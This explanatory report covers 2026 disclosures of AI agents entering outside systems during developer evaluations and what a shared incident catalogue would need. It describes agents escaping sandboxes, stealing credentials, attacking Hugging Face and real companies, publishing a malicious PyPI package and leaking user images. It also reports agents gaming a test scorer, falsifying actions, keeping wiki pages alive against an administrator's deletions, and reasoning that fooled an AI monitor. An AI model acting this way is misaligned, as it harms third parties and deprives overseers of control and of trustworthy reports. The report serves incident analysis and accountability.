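# AI agents that entered outside computer systems: what companies have disclosed, and what a shared incident catalogue would need

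## What does it mean for an AI agent to access an outside system without authorisation?

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta acknowledged that AI agents they were training or testing had entered the computer systems of organisations that had never agreed to take part. An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it take actions, such as running code or using websites, to pursue a goal. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* (2026) collects the four companies' cases for general readers, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has reported a case from its own testing. These accounts differ a good deal in what they cover. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* (2026), an opinion article, argues that the world lacks a common record of such failures.

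In one case, Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4.7 a security exercise that involved breaking into a fictional company's network and fetching a hidden piece of text. The fictional company happened to share its name with a real website, and the test machine had an internet connection that nobody had noticed. When the model had trouble reaching the mock target, it broke into the real company instead. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it extracted credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data.

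Whether the attack was "unauthorised" depends on whose authorisation we mean. Anthropic had told the model to attack, but had neither told it to attack that company nor ruled the company out. The company had not agreed to anything.

### Agents, runs and transcripts

A chatbot produces text and waits for a reply, whereas an agent acts, reads the result and chooses its next action, often for hours without human involvement. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) calls the things an agent acts through "tools", such as a browser, a coding environment or a bank account, and the code that passes text between the model and its tools "scaffolding". The same model can be a chatbot in one product and an agent in another. The damage an agent can do depends on its tools and network connection as well as on the model.

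A run is one attempt by one agent, or one set of agents, at one task. In a September follow-up, Anthropic (2026) reports that the runs behind its incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and that in one of them the model took about 1,880 actions. One incident can include several runs. Four runs of the exercise described above attacked the same company, and Anthropic counts them as one incident.

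The transcript is the stored record of a run: the agent's actions, the results, and usually the model's written reasoning (its "chain of thought"). Investigators rely heavily on it because it is often the only evidence of why an agent did something. But models do not write down everything that influences them, and Anthropic now says that it should not have made such strong claims in July about what its models believed, based only on the models' own statements. People can also read only a small fraction of the transcripts. Anthropic's wider search covered roughly 481 million, and after an automated first pass, Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that looked as if they might involve the internet.

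### Why developers set agents to attack things

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves, and developers run many of them before release. A model that can find and exploit weaknesses in software is useful to criminals too, so developers run security evaluations to learn how good the model is at this before deciding what protections to ship with it. The usual format is the capture-the-flag task, a long-standing exercise for human security specialists, in which the agent must break into a mock system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The task takes place in a test environment, which is the computers and network set up for the run. A test environment with no route to the outside is called a sandbox.

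Anthropic began running these evaluations in February 2025 with 40 capture-the-flag challenges. It now also buys some evaluations from outside firms, which offer more varied scenarios and an independent view of the model. One of them, Irregular, built the exercise with the unfortunate company name. Test designers deliberately include realistic details because a model's performance against an obviously fake target would be weak evidence of how it performs against a real one. As a side effect, a realistic-looking system gives an agent no clear sign that it has left the exercise.

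Evaluators often switch some safeguards off during a test. A model on general release comes with monitoring for misuse and with classifiers, which are filters that detect and block help with cyberattacks. If these stay on, the test mostly measures the filters, but evaluators want to know how much the underlying model could do for someone who got past them. Some safeguards can remain even when a test is described as "safeguards off". The models in Anthropic's incidents had still gone through their normal safety training, although the company sometimes tests versions without it.

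With the filters gone, protection depends mostly on how well the test environment is isolated. Anthropic concedes that testing in this way is safe only with proper containment. Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security company Acalvio, said in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* that if safety testing depends entirely on the environment holding, the environment is the vulnerability. That seems right about the engineering, but it doesn't explain why a model would attack a real company once containment failed.

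Some evaluators deliberately connect agents to the open internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives two reasons: a capable human attacker would have internet access, and the agents needed to download tools. Training creates a similar exposure, even when the assigned task involves no attack. Developers improve an agent by letting it attempt tasks repeatedly and reinforcing what succeeds. An agent that customers will use to search, shop or fill in forms has to practise on something like the real web.

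### Whose permission?

Permission can come from the operator who instructs the agent, the test environment that lets an action through, or the owner of the outside system. An agent often has permission from one of these but not another.

Instructions can leave limits on an agent's authority unstated. In Eurasia Review's everyday examples, an operator may let a research agent inspect code but not contact its maintainer, and may let a purchasing agent compare offers but not place an order. Human employees mostly infer such limits, and operators have tended to assume that models will too. None of the prompts in Anthropic's incidents specified which systems were in scope. AISI had not told its agents to avoid misusing the internet or deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training (training meant to make them behave as their developers intend) needed to be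 told.

Telling the models what they were not authorised to do would probably have helped, within limits. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 transcripts with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. In replays of a different incident, involving Claude Mythos 5, the researchers inserted a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three steps earlier. These replays started in the middle of runs that had already gone wrong, so they are weaker evidence of how well a clear instruction at the outset would have worked.

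The technical layer is simpler to describe, because a connection is either open or closed. Irregular's environment was open to the internet by mistake, and AISI's was open by design. OpenAI's was closed, but *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that OpenAI's models circumvented controls designed to isolate them from the internet before they compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. An open connection does not amount to permission, but Opus 4.7 treated it as something close to permission. In its written reasoning, it correctly identified the company as real, then took it to be a fair target because the exercise network could reach it and the name matched.

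Owners who put a system on the internet give the public some permission to use it, but how much varies. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, lets anyone open an account and propose changes to a project. One of AISI's agents did both, but the change it proposed was malicious, and it used accounts with fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it. GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions broke its terms of service. A weak password doesn't give anyone permission to enter, so the access was fairly clearly unauthorised in the Google case that Tom's Guide describes, where a Gemini model guessed credentials to get into company systems.

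Authorisation is harder to judge on public wikis, because they are meant for strangers to edit. OpenAI's agents used a German wiki to store information and coordinate with each other. When the administrator began deleting their pages in alphabetical order, one agent made a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ" so that it would last longer, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. Any implied permission the agents had at the start probably ended when the administrator began deleting their pages.

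So an agent can stay within one kind of permission while breaking another. AISI's agents used the internet connection that AISI had given them to target people who had given them no permission. They never tried to break out of their sandbox or attack AISI's own systems. Conversely, an agent might alarm its developer by breaking out of its sandbox without accessing anything that belongs to anyone else.

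An AI agent accesses an outside system without authorisation when the system's owner has not permitted the access. Permission from the agent's operator is not a substitute, and neither is a badly configured network that lets the agent through. A model's apparent belief that everything around it was simulated matters a great deal for judging the model, but it does not change whether the company whose database it opened had given permission. An account of an incident should still include what the operator said and what the environment allowed, because these explain how the agent reached the system and who could have stopped it.

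### Who, if anyone, told the agent to do it?

"AI hacking" in a headline can refer to several unrelated things. Even the generally careful Tom's Guide article moves from agents that exceeded their tasks to the risk that a reader's own assistant will encounter malicious instructions, a separate problem for which someone else is responsible.

Sometimes a person uses an agent to attack computer systems. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that a state-linked group had used Claude to run an espionage campaign. In such cases the user is the wrongdoer, because the agent is doing what the user wants.

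Sometimes an outsider hijacks someone else's agent through prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or document that the agent will read, and the agent follows them. Ezell and colleagues cite an exploit of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, in which testers acting as attackers hid instructions in an email and extracted sensitive information without the user's knowledge.

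An AI company can also be the victim of an ordinary break-in, in which a thief takes customer data or the model itself. A presentation from the US standards agency NIST, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), lists "victim or target" among the roles AI can play in a security incident.

The incidents that the developers and AISI disclosed in 2026 are of another sort. No user, operator or attacker asked for the intrusion, and the agent arrived at it while working on its task. US agencies call this a "control incident", and they leave out actions that an adversary directed, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains. (Their documents speak of "super intelligence" or "SI" because a presidential order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence", and according to MeriTalk's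 *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* it covers exactly the same technologies.)

The boundaries are not entirely sharp. The Opus 4.7 case counts as uninstructed because the capture-the-flag task concerned a mock company, and nobody at Anthropic or Irregular wanted a real one attacked. One could still say that the model followed a badly drafted instruction, since such a task is an order to attack. In AISI's incident, one agent tried to plant hidden instructions where other AI systems might pick them up. Had that worked, an AI agent rather than a person would have hijacked another system.

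The owner of a compromised server may see only a stolen password and some odd traffic, and cannot tell from that whether a criminal, a hijacked assistant or a test run that went astray was responsible. Whoever ran the agent has the transcript that would settle the question.

### Telling the victim and telling the public

Several parties have a stake in that evidence: the developer that built the model; any outside evaluator that ran the test, such as Irregular or AISI; the affected organisation, which owns a system that the agent reached or changed; the authorities; and the public. The affected organisation may not have been the target. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude published a malicious software package for someone else to find, and a security company's automated scanner installed it. One body can have two of these roles, as AISI does by being both an evaluator and part of government.

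Notification means telling an affected organisation or an authority about an incident, whether or not it becomes public, while disclosure means making a public statement about it. The US agencies' October guidance has separate practices for coordinating with affected parties, notifying government and sharing information publicly. National Law Review notes that the first practice extends to organisations that were not the agent's final target. NIST's workshop slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), use "incident reporting" only for formal notification to a designated government body, which is narrower than everyday usage.

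Notifying an affected organisation and publishing an account also serve different needs. The organisation needs times, addresses and a list of stolen credentials quickly so that it can lock the intruder out. Other developers and the public want to know what went wrong and whether it could happen elsewhere, and can wait a few days. AISI notified GitHub before publishing, and they worked together to remove what the agents had left behind. Anthropic notified Irregular and began contacting the three affected organisations on 27 July. When it published on 30 July, it had reached only two of them, neither of which had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic's public account does not name the organisations, so outsiders cannot ask them for their accounts of what happened.

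## What has OpenAI disclosed, and how did its account change?

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. It has since added to that account several times, mostly by starting the story earlier or including more organisations. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, gives the fullest account of the breach itself and ends with a table of events timed to the minute.

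### Warnings from April to early July

OpenAI's agents worked in sandboxes, many of which had no internet connection. OpenAI gave the agents access to a package service called Artifactory so they could install software. OpenAI hosted the service on its own network, and it could download things from the internet for the agents. The agents shared the service, so one agent could leave a file there and another could find it.

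The first such file that OpenAI knows of dates from 20 April. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that unintentionally depended on documents it could not open. It tried to make Artifactory fetch them, but failed and left a file behind. Four days later an agent that needed a missing protein database file wrote a note asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using Artifactory as a message board. On 26 May agents reached the internet through it. The same day, agents on an unrelated workload found Hugging Face users' publicly exposed access tokens and used them to set up a repository and a small relay on the site. OpenAI's agents were misusing Hugging Face accounts more than six weeks before the breach, though OpenAI has no evidence that connects the two episodes.

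An OpenAI team noticed some of the message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym, a set of capture-the-flag tasks each based on a known flaw in a program, gained administrator control of Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the following day. Responders traced it to the evaluation and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a way further into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

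The activity continued until it caused an Artifactory outage late on 4 July. Responders then found the administrator-level compromise. They rebuilt the service, withdrew the shared password and reported the flaw to the vendor. The security evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI writes that the message board and its significance "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for incident response at that time. Responders had described the board on 27 June, so the information seems to have been lost within the company.

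### The breach

Agents regained internet access at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, and by that evening they had a new message board. Some searched for anything connected with ExploitGym. On 9 July, agents took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company, which gave them a base outside OpenAI. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board.

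Early on 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset designed to make a Hugging Face server expose its own credentials while processing it. By that afternoon, agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours, they went from having access to one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. Before Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July, they also copied source code and proposed a change to one of its private projects, but the change never went into use.

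By OpenAI's count, agents ran code on 41 of the production workers (the servers that process datasets) and gained full control of at least one machine. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and messaging system. They also read some private data and copied rows from private datasets into public ones. In *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download.

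Published dates for the attack vary because accounts start from different events. The agents escaped OpenAI's test environment on 8 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face worked from logs on an outside sandbox that the agents had used, so its start date probably reflects preparation for the attack. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to between 11 and 13 July, and outside investigators from METR also date the start of the attack to 11 July. Some accounts extend the attack to 16 July, the day Hugging Face publicly disclosed it.

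### How each company found out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with an AI system that sifts its security alerts. When its staff tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model they could run on their own machines. By 16 July they knew that an autonomous agent was responsible, but not whose it was or which model powered it. They published their findings and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

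OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. (The developer Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, gives 16 July, based on OpenAI's August talk at the Black Hat security conference.) On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity around Artifactory credentials. By then, agents were breaking into OpenAI's own research computers, where they gained administrator access to a cluster and read 956 stored secrets. Responders saw no link to Hugging Face at first.

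On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and told Hugging Face so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of the credentials after the break-in to its own systems, and its evidence included the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

OpenAI says the agents' attack on its own computers was separate from the chain of events that led to Hugging Face. OpenAI discovered what its agents had done to Hugging Face because they later attacked OpenAI too. If they had stopped on 13 July, it is unclear when OpenAI would have noticed, although Hugging Face might have traced the server name first.

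### What METR found

The main outside check on OpenAI's account comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's premises in July and August. Greenblatt came from a second research group, Redwood Research. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts. After they pointed out gaps, it provided the contents of the message board and more transcripts, for a total of about 1,300 with the agents' reasoning intact.

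OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 of them used the board, where they posted over 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, including over 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours when the attack began.

Many agents recognised that they had gone beyond what they were allowed to do. In the transcripts OpenAI quotes in its 26 August summary, one agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another waited until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and treated that as authorisation. Some agents refused and left. The agents' instructions had told them to use only the intended flaw in the target program, so a missing rule can't explain what they did, at least in the evaluation.

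OpenAI first said that the agents targeted Hugging Face to get the answers to the test, and Hugging Face had reached the same conclusion. METR thinks the agents were trying to cheat, but that the answers were not their main reason for targeting Hugging Face. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its hidden texts, so they could already produce the right answer to any task. They had also read the ExploitGym paper and expected the automatic scorer to fail any solution that did not use the intended flaw, but on many tasks that flaw could not be exploited. The agents therefore wanted to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it, and hoped that records of other runs on Hugging Face would show them.

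OpenAI's version of the test did not make this check. The agents could have handed in the text they already had and passed.

OpenAI's publications of 26 August aren't entirely clear about the agents' motive. OpenAI writes in the technical report that the agents were looking for solutions online, while the summary also describes their preoccupation with the scorer. METR's explanation seems better supported than the search for solutions, since agents that had concluded their task was impossible had little reason to steal a solution to it.

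METR's investigators acknowledge several weaknesses in their evidence. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They caught these agents making mistakes and could not rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading. They also could not query the research model behind about 95% of the activity, because OpenAI had cut off access to it. At least 96 transcripts contained actions that the agents under investigation had falsified while testing ways to fool the scorer. The investigators found only small, obvious falsifications but could have missed subtler ones.

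OpenAI also agreed the scope of the work with METR and could remove non-public information from the result. The investigators did not examine the warnings from May, the attack on OpenAI's own computers, or how well OpenAI responded. They confirmed a good deal about what the agents did between 8 and 13 July, but OpenAI is the only source for what its staff knew and when.

### Causes, according to OpenAI

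OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to the test and partly to how it had trained the models. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up. The longer OpenAI let them work, the more likely they were to probe the sandbox and find the board.

Training had rewarded similar conduct. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward, which made such shortcuts more likely. In another, an agent had to make a post on a mock social media site show a particular time, but the site had no function for setting it. The agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine and used them to change the time, and OpenAI writes that cases like this also earned a reward.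 Agents tried to probe the surrounding infrastructure increasingly often during one training run that contributed to the research model.

OpenAI was not using some of its normal safeguards. It monitored the written reasoning of many of its agents for signs of trouble, but not in these evaluations. It calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be right, but OpenAI had improved its monitoring with this incident in mind, so the result is weaker evidence that the monitors would catch a different one. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it uses in its commercial products could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym.

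### The review widens

OpenAI began disclosing that other organisations were involved on 28 July, in an update that Fortune (2026) describes as seven bullet points. It disclosed that agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident, and "a few" more during other evaluations. OpenAI said it had found nothing else as severe. The US congressman Casar (2026) asked for the logs on 10 August, and complained on 2 September that OpenAI's reply did not include them.

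Researchers outside OpenAI, led by the Nightingale Collective, expanded the account on 4 September, when they reported finding roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, the German wiki that OpenAI's agents had used to coordinate. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting misaligned, or unintended, behaviour. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had kept quiet about the wiki for weeks. Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI on 9 September that the agents' campaign was larger than the company had previously disclosed.

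On 25 September OpenAI published a broader update. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that OpenAI had first understood the Hugging Face breach mainly as a security issue, and now attributed it to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". This change widens the search, because an agent that fills a wiki with notes may not have hacked anything, and a review that looked only for break-ins could miss it. OpenAI now calls such behaviour "agent spam" and lists it beside more familiar problems, such as bypassing access controls and using exposed credentials.

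By then, dozens of organisations had received a notification. Some were governments and universities, partly because agents doing research tend to go to official sources. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* that agents had read US Census data using public keys and reposted data from the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

The 53 leaked images came from ChatGPT users. OpenAI had stripped them of identifying details and kept them as training material, and its agents posted them to image-hosting sites through unlisted links. OpenAI got most of them removed. According to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Says Agents Leaked 53 Private Images From ChatGPT Users* (2026), the company said publicly that it could not notify the people concerned because its methods and privacy policy prevent it from linking an image to a user. The public disclosure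 is the only notice these users will get, and they can't tell from it whether their pictures were among the 53.

On 30 September, two days after publishing details of intrusions into Australian government sites, OpenAI said it had notified more than 100 organisations. That count runs to 26 September, one day after the update that gave the number as "dozens", so the difference may reflect loose wording more than new discoveries. According to Infobae's *OpenAI notificó a más de 100 organizaciones sobre la actividad maliciosa* (2026), OpenAI notifies an organisation if an agent got past its security controls without permission or disrupted its service. It also sends a notice when it is unsure whether data was meant to be public. A notice does not mean that an agent reached private information or compromised a system.

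The review behind these notices covers some 50 petabytes of records, which OpenAI is searching month by month. AI systems filter the material in three rounds before researchers look at what is left. The review uses nearly 7,000 specialised processors and costs over half a million dollars a day, and OpenAI expects it to take months. In a statement quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026), OpenAI also conceded that some models "did not have the ideal restrictions applied", so in those cases an agent may not have needed to escape containment to reach outside systems.

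On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all work with the research model behind the breach and with models derived from it. By 26 August, it had also paused reinforcement learning (the trial-and-error stage of training) on its latest models intended for release. It was slowly restarting some research under tighter monitoring, but its largest planned training run remained on hold.

### What changed between versions, and what is missing

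| Subject | First account, 21 July | Later accounts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The more capable model | A "pre-release model" | A research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release (28 July) |
| Route to the internet | Agents moved through the research network until they reached a connected machine | Agents made Artifactory send requests for them (26 August) |
| Contact between agents | No mention | An unsanctioned message board, with precursors since May (August) |
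| Earlier warnings | No mention | Signs in April and May, and an alert on 27 June (26 August) |
| Outside organisations | Hugging Face | Four accounts on four more services (28 July); dozens of organisations (25 September); more than 100 (30 September) |

Some of OpenAI's reassurances were narrower than they sounded. On 28 July it stated that no model planned for upcoming release had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. A month later it disclosed that a different internal model, from the same family as its forthcoming Astra, had regained administrator control of OpenAI's own Artifactory service on 19 July, using material that earlier agents had left behind. In August it wrote that the Hugging Face activity had not affected its customers' data, and in September it disclosed that agents had posted user images during other work. These statements don't contradict each other, but a reader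 who had seen only the earlier ones would have underestimated the problems.

In its first account, OpenAI also credited its security team with discovering the activity internally. That is true of the activity on OpenAI's network, but Hugging Face had by then detected, stopped and announced the breach of its own systems.

OpenAI has still not released the full logs, so outsiders depend on its summaries and on METR's. It generally withholds the names of the organisations it has notified, and it uses only the name "Organization 1" for a company whose service the agents used to store stolen credentials. Citing intellectual property, it had METR leave out some details of how it trained and used the research model. It declined to explain how it knew that the 53 images came from users. It also has not explained why the on-call staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June, or how far up the company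 the warnings from May went. In the August report, OpenAI said it was still reviewing how staff handled those early warnings.

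## What have Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed?

OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face on 21 July led, directly or indirectly, to most of the other discoveries. On 23 July Anthropic began searching the transcripts of its own security evaluations for runs in which Claude had reached the internet from a test environment that should have been offline. It found worrying transcripts that day and stopped all its security evaluations. On 24 July it identified three incidents, all in test environments that Irregular had built. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and two days later Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had done something similar. Cases from Meta and Google followed. The earliest incidents Anthropic knew of at that point dated from April, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed them when they happened.

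### Anthropic's first three incidents

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have had internet access had found six in which it broke into outside systems. Those six runs made up three incidents. Each time, the prompt had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open, which Anthropic blamed on a misunderstanding with Irregular. The models did not have to escape from anything, and they got into the systems with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords.

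In one incident, which comprised four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as a fictional target. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions against the intended target before it looked elsewhere. It recognised in all four runs that the company was real, but that never led it to stop.

Anthropic disclosed in July that credentials had been stolen and that Claude had accessed a database and seen live data, but not that it had destroyed any. According to Anthropic's report of 9 September, the model also downloaded all the users' email addresses, copied chat histories and deleted a user's account, and the attack ended when the affected company's server stopped responding.

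The second incident involved Claude Mythos 5. Inside the exercise, the model found a fictional company's setup instructions for new employees, which included installing a package from PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. No such package existed. Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious one under that name and wait for the fictional company to install it.

Mythos 5 needed a PyPI account to upload its malicious package. The account required an email address, and the email providers it tried wanted a phone number. The model looked for a free number, then for money to buy one, including by testing credentials for payment processors and searching for cryptocurrency. None of this worked, but it then found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked. PyPI's security systems removed the package in less than an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. Anthropic believes that all 15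 belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into the company's live database. It was preparing another malicious package when the session timed out.

Mythos 5 had considered early on that it might be on the real internet, and wrote that publishing the package would then be a real attack and "NOT okay". But it concluded that the environment was staged, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. When the security companies' scanners began installing the package, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

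In the third incident, an internal research model was still working on its assigned target when the test environment shut the machine down at its 24-hour limit. The model searched for the target and reached the public internet. It ran a long series of checks to test whether this internet was real, and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. It then scanned roughly 9,000 targets, mistook neighbouring machines for those of other contestants, and broke into a real company's application. When it later found the company's name, it concluded that the target was real and out of scope, and stopped.

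The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 accepted the signs and carried on, Mythos 5 explained them away, and the research model misread them for a long time before it stopped. Anthropic noted in July that the newest model had behaved best, which would fit a trend of more advanced models responding more appropriately. It also warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison, and its later experiments supported this warning.

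### From operational failure to misalignment

Anthropic said in July that the incidents were closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (The harness is the software that runs the test.) It argued, roughly, that the models had been given an attack task and false information about where they were, so they attacked what they could reach because they believed it was all part of the exercise. Anthropic also contrasted these incidents with the behavior of OpenAI's models, which had exploited an unknown flaw to get out of isolation.

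A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described an operational security failure and two alignment problems, which the September report calls biased reasoning and recklessness. Biased reasoning means interpreting evidence selectively, in ways that justify what the model is already doing. Recklessness means continuing a task even when this could cause harm.

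The evidence for biased reasoning is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed each result the model had received during the incident, without any context, to a separate copy of the model. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. In the original run, Mythos 5 had clearly said so about 1% of the time. The model could evidently read the evidence correctly, but something about being in the middle of the task stopped it from doing so.

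Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether it might be affecting real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published, that rate had fallen close to zero, even though the evidence that the internet was real had grown. The model admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when the researchers described the question as a private note that its operators would not read, and in 13% when they did not.

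If a false belief had caused the attack, correcting the belief should have prevented it. Anthropic tested this by adding signs of a real system to the transcript just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan. In these replays the model said its target might be real 88% of the time, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only a flat statement that the machine was live on the public internet kept it from uploading the package by its original route, and in 22% of those replays it then searched for a simulated way to upload it. This is a serious problem for the July explanation. The belief did matter when the model was told outright that the machine was live, but a considerable chance of harming real people did not stop it.

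Opus 4.7 needed a different explanation, because it had never denied that its target was real. When asked whether it had authorisation, it answered yes in 75% of replays. When then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, it said every time that it did not have permission. It could have worked this out during the attack, but it hardly ever raised the question.

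The research model looks worse than it did in July. When Anthropic replayed the model's transcript from the point where it had recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. Its original decision to stop, which Anthropic had cited as grounds for cautious optimism, may have been luck. The model might still have stopped later in a longer run if each step gave it another small chance to do so, but Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances add up that way.

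Anthropic also examined the models' internal activity with interpretability tools, which are meant to translate it into words. The tools gave some hints that Mythos 5 had doubts it never wrote down. Anthropic considers the results inconclusive, partly because the tools can produce false translations.

Biased reasoning can also mislead the people and programs monitoring a model. Anthropic tested an AI monitor that reads transcripts after the fact, and it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident. Mythos 5's written reasoning had in effect convinced the monitor that the internet was simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning and left only the actions, the monitor flagged about half of them.

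Anthropic has not found a single root cause, but it now thinks that dropping one type of training exercise was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's behaviour. It trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first version's training included some tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and the model could earn a reward only by accepting failure. Anthropic left these tasks out of the second version's training because it had weak evidence that they made the model lazy. It also penalised the second version for asking unnecessary questions. Anthropic released the second version, which employees found much more usable and which scored only slightly worse on alignment tests.

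### Do newer models behave better?

Anthropic tested several models in a simulation of the capture-the-flag incidents, in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of runs. The rate was 33% for Mythos 5.1 and 31% for Opus 5, both newer models.

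These rates are hard to interpret. An automated auditor ran the scenarios and tried to draw out bad behaviour, so the figures are probably higher than a fixed test would produce. The newer models took severely harmful actions only in runs where their output correctly described the environment as fake. Attacking a simulation is not obviously wrong if the model has correctly identified it as one, but this is little reassurance because the models in the real incidents also described their environments as fake, and were mistaken.

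The newer models took severely harmful actions less often than Mythos 5, but not less often than every model before it. Opus 4.8 did somewhat worse than the newer models, at 39%, but Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which had both caused incidents of their own, took such actions in only 21% and 22% of runs. Mythos 5 looks more like an outlier than part of a steady trend. On a separate test of whether models would try to get out of a sandbox during ordinary software work, the newer models looked better than all of their predecessors. Mythos 5.1 never tried and Opus 5 tried in 15% of runs, compared with 59% for Mythos 5 and 70% for the older Sonnet 4.6.

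Anthropic also recreated a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face as a test. None of its released models carried out the attack. A version of Opus 4.8 did in 38% of runs, after Anthropic had deliberately trained it on tasks it could pass by cheating. This fits OpenAI's suspicion that rewarding shortcuts in training contributed to the real attack.

Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, but it no longer treats the open connection as an excuse for the models. It also reports that each model worked alone, kept to its assigned task and never tried to hide what it had done.

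Outsiders can check some of this, because Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript with light redactions. It has also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of at least eight weeks, compared with the six days METR had at OpenAI. METR is to have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and to employees who may share confidential information.

### What the first review missed

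Anthropic found a fourth incident in August, while collecting transcripts to give to METR. It had used AI agents to search for runs with internet access, and they had missed a set of transcripts. One of these, from January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The earliest known break-in was therefore three months earlier than Anthropic had reported in July.

The model had accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it the same network address as another machine. It determined that the task was now impossible and tried to end it, but the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured its own software. The model tried to end the task seven more times. It also explored its environment, found a way onto the internet and found a third party's machine. A password in a file there gave it administrator access. It collected more credentials, changed settings to make the machine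 easier to get into, and read one person's private information. The run ended when the model had used up its token budget.

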